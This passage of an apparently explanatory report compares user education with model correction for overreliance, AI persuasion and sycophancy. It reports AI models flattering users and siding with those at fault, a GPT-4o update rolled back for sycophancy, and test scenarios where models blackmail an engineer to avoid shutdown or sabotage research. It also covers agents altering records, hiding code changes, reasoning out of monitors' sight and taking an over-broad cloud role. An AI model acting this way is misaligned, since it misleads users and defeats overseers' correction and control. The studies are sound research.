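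He and colleagues tested a lesson that taught users about their own ability rather than about the AI system. They suspected that people who overrate their own ability reject advice they need. They asked 249 people recruited online to solve logic questions, each with a short argument and four possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's choice and could change their own. The system was right on four of every six questions. After the first six questions, half of the participants answered four more with a tutorial that gave the right answer and explained why any mistaken choice was wrong. The other half answered the same four without feedback. Everyone then answered a final six questions.

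People who had overrated their score on the first six questions agreed with the system less often than the others and got 45 per cent of the answers right. After the tutorial, people who had misjudged their score were off by an average of 1.14 questions instead of 1.67, but they did not rely on the system any better overall. Those who had overrated themselves went from 46 to 51 per cent correct, which could easily be chance, while those who had underrated themselves fell from 73 to 55 per cent.

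He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave participants who had underestimated themselves an illusion of being better than the system. Another explanation is that someone who guesses three and scores five has often been lucky, and will tend to do worse in the next round with or without a tutorial. The same effect exaggerates the gain in self-knowledge, because the researchers left out of that analysis everyone whose first estimate was exact and could therefore only get worse. A safer comparison, between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not, showed no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the final six questions.

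In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people look for an AI system's mistakes in a debugging exercise. The study's 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The AI system gave a verdict on each review and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. It was right on eight reviews in ten. In the debugging exercise, participants went through eight further reviews, corrected the highlighting where it seemed misleading, said whether the verdict was right and then learned the answer.

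The exercise did not improve their judgment. Their accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent. When they were initially wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 30 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent before the exercise. When they were initially right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 61 per cent of the time, down from 64. These changes did not differ significantly from those in a group who saw the eight reviews without the exercise, so the exercise may have been useless rather than harmful.

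One likely flaw is that the system misjudged half of the reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of those in the test. Participants already underrated the system, guessing that it got fewer than six in ten right, just as the NASA students had underrated their aid. Seeing it make so many errors in the exercise was unlikely to correct that belief.

Simply telling people to be sceptical has worked no better. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes while the AI system's advice got steadily worse. Urging them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, even though the advice was unreliable.

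### A short text for secondary pupils

Estonia is one of several countries that decided to bring chatbots into secondary schools. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a short text could prepare Estonian pupils for this. The sample was small, with 36 pupils aged 18 or 19 from ten schools. The researchers randomly assigned 19 pupils to read an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, what its main weaknesses are and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. On average, the full text took 4.3 minutes to read and the introduction took 0.9 minutes.

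The pupils then tried eight mathematical puzzles from a contest for 13- and 14-year-olds. Each puzzle had a screenshot of ChatGPT's actual solution below it, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils decided whether to use each solution, and if they declined, they chose from four other answers.

| Response to ChatGPT's solution | Pupils who read the lesson | Pupils who read the introduction |
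|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right solution | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference on wrong solutions is compatible with no effect. Given how much the pupils varied, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a cut of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The difference on right solutions was large and statistically significant, with the taught pupils rejecting nearly twice as many right solutions as the untaught pupils.

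Some of that increase may come from pupils who wanted to work the puzzle out alone, which a teacher might welcome. The experiment still counted declining a right solution as underreliance. Once a pupil declined ChatGPT's solution, the researchers removed its answer from the options, so a pupil who had declined a right solution could no longer choose the right answer. Pupils who wanted to check a solution before accepting it had to do so before making their first choice.

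Even when pupils rejected a wrong solution from ChatGPT, they usually chose another wrong one. Across both groups, they did so after 47 of 69 rejections and found the right answer after the other 22. A lesson about ChatGPT can make pupils doubt its answers, but it does not teach them the mathematics they need to correct those answers.

The pupils' own reports help explain why the text did so little. Those who read it felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known the limitations. The text also didn't make them think for longer. Pupils who took longer over a decision accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones.

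The researchers did not test the pupils again later, so nobody knows whether either effect lasted. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text did reduce both overreliance and underreliance. They note that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems used in earlier experiments. Because the findings conflict and the pupil study had only 36 participants, it would be rash to conclude that such texts generally backfire.

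### Better judgment or more distrust

An invented example shows how to tell better judgment from general distrust. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. Before a lesson, a user accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. After the lesson, those figures fall to 75 and 60 per cent.

| Invented example: 100 answers, 90 right | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
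|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 9 | 22.5 |
| Answers handled correctly | 83 | 71.5 |

The lesson reduces the number of wrong answers a user accepts by a quarter, but the user also rejects 13.5 more right answers to avoid two wrong ones. The lesson is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 6.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true when the question is about the dose of a medicine.

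The user might still have become better at telling the two kinds of answer apart, with caution as a separate change. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, a way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. It gives a measure of discrimination:

discrimination = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. A user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. In the example, the score is 0.44 before the lesson and 0.42 afterwards. The user has therefore learned to reject answers more often, but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If the lesson had lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 60 per cent and left acceptance of right ones at 90, the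 score would have risen to 1.03.

Applying the same formula to the average rates in the Estonian experiment gives about 0.73 for the pupils who didn't have the lesson and 0.37 for those who did. By this measure, the pupils who had the lesson were more suspicious and also worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, although averages from such small groups could be misleading.

Distrust does more damage when the system is more accurate, as with the doctors reviewing MAI-DxO's diagnoses. Half of the solutions in the Estonian experiment were wrong. If pupils behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, then for every 100 answers the lesson would prevent fewer than one acceptance of a wrong answer and cause about 16 extra rejections of right ones. Current models seldom fail at puzzles of this kind, so the 90% case is closer to what a pupil would face today on that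 task.

Distrust of AI advice can also look like expertise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80 per cent of the time. When the advice came with the relevant words highlighted, the tutors misjudged 65 per cent of the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, while the others misjudged 79 per cent. The tutors therefore did better on a measure of overreliance alone. But over all the cases, they were right 71 per cent of the time and the others 76 per cent, because the tutors overrode so much good advice.

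### A two-hour workshop on questioning the answer

A longer lesson that included practice has produced more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at one French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. Those in the workshop learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be incomplete or wrong, and they discussed faulty answers as a class. In small groups, they then predicted whether a given prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

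Two days later, the taught pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help, and the untaught pupils did the same exercise. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. Half the prompts omitted information the chatbot needed, and the pupils did not know this.

| Behaviour | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
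| Used a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The taught pupils used significantly fewer poor prompts, while the difference on good prompts could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence of better judgment than the table suggests, because a direct test of whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones was not significant, and neither was the difference in the pupils' discrimination scores. Firmer evidence is that the taught pupils' opinions on whether the chatbot's answer was correct tracked the quality of the prompt behind it more closely than the untaught pupils' did.

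The workshop also made it less harmful for pupils to reject a good prompt. Untaught pupils' final answers tended to be worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but taught pupils' answers did not, apparently because the taught pupils could write an adequate replacement. In the Estonian experiment, by contrast, pupils who rejected a solution usually had nothing better to replace it with. Asking follow-up questions also makes doubt less harmful, since a pupil who doubts an answer and asks for more has not yet discarded it.

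The study has several limitations. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not pupils at random, so the two groups may already have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker pupils, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. Clerc and colleagues did not plant wrong answers and count how many each group accepted, so their results can't be compared with the Estonian ones. They explicitly left some skills out of the workshop and the tests, such as recognising flattery, deciding when not to use AI and checking facts against outside sources.

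Two days is a short delay, though most experiments on these lessons had no delay. The pupils could also use the chatbot throughout, so their slightly higher scores do not show that they had learned more science.

### Knowing more about AI without using it better

Many courses measure success by asking people what they have learned. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that a study by Cao and colleagues found that five three-minute videos about AI raised people's knowledge and their confidence in using it. But in the French school, pupils' own ratings of their attitudes to AI and their understanding of it were unrelated to how well they did with the chatbot (the correlation with their final scores was 0.01).

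Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated more. The study included no teaching, so it cannot show that lessons cause overconfidence. But it suggests that a rise in confidence after a course should not count as a success unless performance also rises.

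Lack of motivation explains at most part of the problem. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People working without the model got 27 per cent right, and people who had it got 9 per cent. Paying people for accuracy raised the latter score to 16 per cent, recovering less than half of the loss. Accountability had likewise reduced errors among the NASA students without eliminating them.

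One way round these difficulties is to teach people which questions to ask a chatbot, so that they don't have to judge each answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* with about 600 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. Some watched a short animation about asking it health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Both the animation and the images made people less willing to ask about higher-risk health problems but did not change their willingness to ask about lower-risk ones. General distrust would have reduced both. However, the trial measured intentions, and someone with chest pain may not act on an intention formed in an online survey.

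### Playing the part of a model in training

The lessons so far are about mistakes, but a chatbot can also try to change what the user does. Knowing how it was built might help people resist. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which the player acts as a language model going through training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates prewritten example answers, and finally chooses between two acceptable replies to earn a higher reward. At one stage players produce messages persuading someone to lose weight, and at another they see how a model uses emotion and personal details to persuade.

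The researchers recruited American adults online in December 2025 and analysed data from 274 of them. About half played the game, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money for no particular cause, by any means. The third helped the person choose a hotel and steered them towards certain "Featured" hotels.

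Playing the game cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, which means the share of people persuaded fell by less than that. In the group that watched the video, 32.4 per cent gave money to the chatbot with no cause. Applying the overall cut in odds to that figure gives about 22 per cent, so roughly a third fewer people would pay, which would still be a worthwhile result for 15 minutes.

The result is also fragile. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the plausible range for the cut in odds ran from 4 to 65 per cent. When the researchers also adjusted for which chatbot each person had faced, the range widened to between 1 and 66 per cent. The study had a single session, the persuasion followed almost immediately, and participants knew any payment was simulated. A game is also more engaging than an 11-minute history video, so part of the effect might come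 from players being more alert afterwards.

It is doubtful that players learned to tell honest requests from malicious ones. The share of people persuaded fell for all three chatbots, including the one collecting for children, and Fan and colleagues accept that the game seems to build general resistance. They also point to some signs of discernment. Among people who paid, players gave more on average than the video group to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages cover only the people who were persuaded, and the game affected who was persuaded. Some players may have refused small donations they would otherwise have made, which would raise the average without anyone becoming more generous.

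The other sign is that players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and more socially responsible than the video group did. Fan and colleagues treat the chatbot as an ethical persuader and take the ratings as encouraging. But by their own analysis, it relied heavily on slanted information and suggestions of scarcity to promote the featured hotels. Players who found it especially truthful may have been less discerning, even if fewer of them booked the hotel it promoted.

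It is also unclear why the game worked. Players scored higher than the video group on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. Producing persuasive messages may have made players quicker to recognise the techniques, though the experiment did not test this. If that is why the game worked, a lesson on sales techniques might work as well as one about language models.

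### Stronger persuaders and larger audiences

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are very persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had outperformed debate champions and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. As a rough illustration, suppose that a canvasser persuades 10 per cent of people to give and an AI system persuades 30 per cent. If LLMimic also cut the odds by 42 per cent against that system, the system would still persuade about 20 per cent, twice as many as the canvasser. The lesson would have removed about half of the AI's advantage, on the generous assumption that it works as well against a more persuasive system and when real money is at stake.

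*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points. The small covert effect is reassuring, because slow, secret influence is what a lesson would have most trouble teaching people to notice. But lessons that mainly help people recognise persuasion may not protect them much, since people were moved most when the persuasion was open.

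Being persuaded is not necessarily a mistake, since some of those people may have heard a good argument for the first time. A lesson that made everyone immune to arguments from machines would lower both figures, but that immunity would be a form of underreliance.

Security training gives the best indication of what happens when an organisation teaches thousands of busy people to spot deception. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,000 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Employees who received training after clicking on a link failed later tests only about 2 percentage points less often than those who received none. Those who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most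 people spent less than a minute on the training page. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a request to update a password, while about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Phishing differs from a chatbot's error or sales pitch, but it too reaches people while they are thinking about something else. A laboratory lesson followed at once by a test does not reproduce that distraction. The researchers recommended that organisations put more effort into technical defences, such as password managers that will not fill in a password on the wrong site.

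## Sycophancy: teaching the user compared with correcting the model

Phishing emails and persuasive chatbots try to change what a person believes or does. A sycophantic chatbot instead makes the person more confident in what they already believe, so a user trained to notice pressure will find little of it. Sycophancy is also one of the few alignment failures for which people have tried both training users and correcting the model. Researchers have taught users to resist it, and OpenAI has withdrawn a model because of it.

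### How training on approval produces agreement

In a late stage of a chatbot's training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the company's criteria, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The last criterion can make the model sycophantic, because a thumbs-up has the same effect whether the user gave it because the answer was correct or because it was welcome. If people tend to reward agreement, training will produce more of it, even though nobody intended that.

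People tend to reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than replies that disapproved of their conduct.

Users are badly placed to correct sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people may take a sycophantic answer as accurate, particularly when it fits what they already believe. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the user already knows the right answer to 80. If the first chatbot's errors fall at random, the user knows enough to catch about eight of them. The second chatbot's errors all come from agreeing with the user's wrong answers, so the user doesn't know enough to catch any of them. In the harm formula, both chatbots have the same error rate, but the share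 of errors missed is about 20 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second.

Personal questions may have no right answer to check the chatbot's reply against. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. Their example is a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. This reply flatters the user while contradicting them, so a user who watched only for agreement would miss the flattery.

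### Novices working with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They repaired one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers designed them to behave alike when a student had no misconception. Before each 10-to-15-minute chat, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program.

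Students achieved on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but overreliance took up about 47 per cent of their working time with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 per cent with the corrective one. The difference therefore came from the model's answers, not from students being more careless with one chatbot.

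Students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Asked what differences they had noticed, 12 of the 24 said none, five mentioned things such as tone or formatting, and only seven described anything related to sycophancy. Some attributed the difference to how they had worded their own questions. The students had used both chatbots within an hour and a half, which gave them a much better chance to spot sycophancy than ordinary users get.

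Frequent users of AI were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, but it did less damage to the accuracy of their beliefs about the task. Experience may therefore give some protection that people can't put into words, though this is tentative because the study had only 24 students.

The experiment probably overstates what a developer could gain by removing sycophancy from a real product. A separate model, which had the solutions to the task, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The corrective chatbot was therefore better informed than an ordinary assistant, which can't correct a misconception it shares with the user.

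### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48 per cent more often than people did.

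To find out how such answers affect users, the researchers ran two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in one of the forum's disputes. Each person read an AI-written reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who received disapproving ones.

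| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in different tones | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect also showed in what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received sycophantic ones.

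In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants who believed it came from AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but it influenced them just as much. A lesson that makes people trust AI less could therefore leave them just as open to flattery. But sycophantic replies did have more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This suggests teaching users specifically that a chatbot is not a neutral judge of their quarrels, though the experiment did not test whether that would help.

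These comparisons don't include a balanced adviser. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the other chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Nobody had judged those real disputes, so some participants may have been right, and the disapproving chatbot may have misled them. The live experiment shows that a chatbot can push people in either direction. The evidence that sycophancy misled people comes from the imagined disputes and depends on accepting the forum's verdict.

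### Teaching people to resist sycophancy

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested lessons on 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. The participants completed four ranking tasks about surviving imagined emergencies, two before the lessons and two after. For each task, they made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

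All 60 participants watched a short video that introduced AI literacy and warned about sycophancy. Then 28 learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for critical evaluation and requesting evidence.

Participants' own rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts' rankings did not. The more of these wrong items someone started with, the more of them appeared in GPT-4o's recommendations, so the people who knew least tended to get the worst advice. Final rankings also tended to be worse when the advice repeated more of the user's errors.

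Compared with general lessons, the special lessons cut the odds of GPT-4o copying a wrong item at the same rank by 74 per cent (odds ratio 0.26). The plausible range is wide, from 27 to 91 per cent. If GPT-4o had been copying half of the wrong items at the same rank, a 74 per cent cut in the odds would reduce that share to about 21 per cent.

But the lessons did not reduce the share of users' wrong items that reappeared somewhere in the advice, or make the final rankings more accurate. Moving a wrong item from second place to fourth makes the copying less exact without making the list much better. Koyuturk and colleagues describe the advice as improved based on the measures of copying, not on a rise in its accuracy.

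One possible explanation is that trained users stopped giving GPT-4o their full ranking but still named the items while discussing them. The researchers had not yet analysed which strategies people used, so this is a guess. They also suggest that some of the repetition may come from language models' tendency to reuse whatever is prominent in a conversation, rather than from flattery. If so, asking the model to be critical would not remove that repetition.

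Both groups heard the warning, so the experiment shows what the special strategies added to it, but not how people would have done without any warning. Accuracy did not detectably rise after the lessons in either group, which gives no reason to think that the warning worked by itself, though a trial of 60 people could have missed a modest gain. The trial may also have exaggerated the drop in copying. The specially trained group started out matching GPT-4o more closely on a related measure, the order of the wrong items, so some of its later decline could be a return to the average.

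Even so, this kind of lesson has an advantage over most of those tested on pupils and the public. It changes what users type, and therefore what the model answers, so it helps even those who can't tell whether the chatbot is flattering them. For example, they can ask for the strongest case against their own view. But it is hard to remember to ask, particularly when the first answer is pleasing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

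On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

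OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, its models should not be sycophantic, but its release process did not test for this. The company took users' approval as evidence that the update was sound and released it, although user approval had also helped to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call".

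Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". This was therefore an alignment failure rather than an honest error.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The correction reached them within about five days of the first release without requiring them to learn anything.

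Withdrawing the update removed an unusually bad case of sycophancy but did not eliminate the problem, because GPT-4o was already sycophantic beforehand. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, and it sided with the people at fault in the disputes they used for their experiments.

Users also contributed to the correction. The update provoked a public backlash, and user feedback was among the signals that OpenAI monitored after the release. So some people can recognise sycophancy, at least when it is extreme. If the developer acts on their complaints, a small minority can protect everybody else, including users who were never taught about sycophancy. This is a reason to teach people to report sycophancy as well as to resist it.

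### How newer models measure

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025, so their percentages may not hold for the models people use at the end of 2026. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations from December 2025 is more recent, but it measures how common serious cases are among all conversations, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose questions likely to expose sycophancy. Neither study shows whether the newest models are better.

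There is better evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip and evaluated the method with public tests. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

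That makes correction look quick and easy, if somebody has already described the failure and built a good test for it. But a bad test could reward the wrong correction. A model that told every user they were at fault would get a perfect score on the 2,000 forum posts, because the community had judged every poster to be in the wrong. A test can detect overcorrection only if it also includes users who are in the right.

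### Whether alignment training carries over

No test can cover everything users will ask, so a correction has to work in situations developers did not train for. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where a model working as an agent could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it misbehaved. They counted the material in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

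| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same amount, with better explanations of the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is the most important because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This training still improved the model's behaviour when it had to act itself, with about a twenty-eighth as much material. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

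People show a similar pattern. A narrow drill produced a narrow skill in the Berlin experiments, while the Dutch pilots' varied practice carried over further. But a developer can try dozens of training methods for a model, keep the one that carries over best and give the result to every user.

These experiments were about blackmail and sabotage, so they bear on sycophancy only indirectly. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would probably not stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training encouraged it. Sycophancy arises in much the same way, when a model is trained on user ratings that favor agreement. Teaching a model good principles may therefore achieve little if later training rewards flattery.

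Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since training can carry over when developers choose the material well, but they can't assume that it has. After the progress on blackmail, for instance, Anthropic explored other simulated settings and found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

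Checking models for misconduct is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who check by reading that reasoning may therefore catch less misconduct. His team is working on ways to inspect the model's internal activity instead.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed and that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts might be harder to find than expected. An October review of this argument by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of how much confidence current methods justify.

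*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

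Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so the veto does not seem to have softened the criticism. The review was about catastrophic harm rather than flattery, but if a developer cannot confidently rule out misalignment where it has looked hardest, users should be cautious about any claim that it has eliminated sycophancy.

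### Comparing the two routes

Correcting the model reaches far more people than teaching users does. Giving all 500 million of ChatGPT's weekly users a 15-minute lesson would have taken 125 million hours, and many would have skipped it. But a correction protects only the users of the corrected product. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested have downloadable weights, and a developer who improves the next version can't recall the copies people already have. A person who has learned to ask for the case against their own view can do so with any chatbot.

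Correction was also fast in the GPT-4o case, but only because OpenAI could roll back to a better version. A rollback can't remove the milder sycophancy that was there all along. Reducing that takes new training and tests, which is slower but probably still faster than teaching the public.

Teaching users and correcting the model both require continued work. Koyuturk and colleagues tested people only during the experiment that taught them, and people forget. Corrected models don't forget in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the improvements survived further training designed to make the model harmless. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and one bad combination of changes undid a restraint on sycophancy that had been working. Developers therefore have to test for sycophancy at every update.

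They may also have a commercial reason not to. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return to the sycophantic adviser. A company that corrects its model could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. OpenAI's withdrawal is a partial counterexample, since its test users had liked the version it withdrew. But OpenAI acted after a public backlash, and there might not be one if the sycophancy were subtler.

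Lessons can go too far and make people reject good answers, and correcting the model can make it contradict people who are right. The model's overcorrection would do more damage because it would reach everyone at once, but it would also be easier to reverse. Even when a model corrects users honestly, it doesn't always persuade them. One student in the debugging experiment dismissed the corrective chatbot's accurate objection to his theory and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. Even with a better model, users still need to be willing to accept that they are wrong, and lessons might help with that.

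Effects on models are much easier to measure than effects on users. Cheng and colleagues tested every model on 11,587 questions and statements, and a developer can repeat such a test before each release. Koyuturk and colleagues had to recruit 60 people and still could not rule out a modest benefit. But the goal of improving a model's test score is to help people make better decisions, and only experiments with people can show whether they do.

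On that measure, the evidence favours correcting the model. In the debugging experiment, the less sycophantic chatbot raised students' share of the possible improvement by about 44 percentage points, while the lessons in the ranking experiment did not detectably improve people's final answers. But the tasks were different, and the researchers designed one of the debugging chatbots to be unusually sycophantic and the other to be unusually well informed. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same task and randomly assign each person to a lesson or no lesson, and to an ordinary or a corrected model. It would also show whether the lesson still helps once the model has improved.

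## AI agents whose actions users must approve

A sycophantic chatbot does harm only when its user acts on the answer, but an AI agent acts by itself, so the user may have to catch a mistake before the agent makes it. Many developers have therefore built agents that stop and ask for permission. This is a user-side safeguard because it works only if the user can tell a bad action from a good one.

### Where a user can step in

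An agent's underlying model reads the request, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it judges the task finished. A user can refuse individual actions, watch the work and interrupt it, or review the result at the end. Some agents first propose a plan and wait for the user to accept it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user sees one command at a time and has to notice when a command does more than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account. A user would need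 to know what that role allowed to refuse it.

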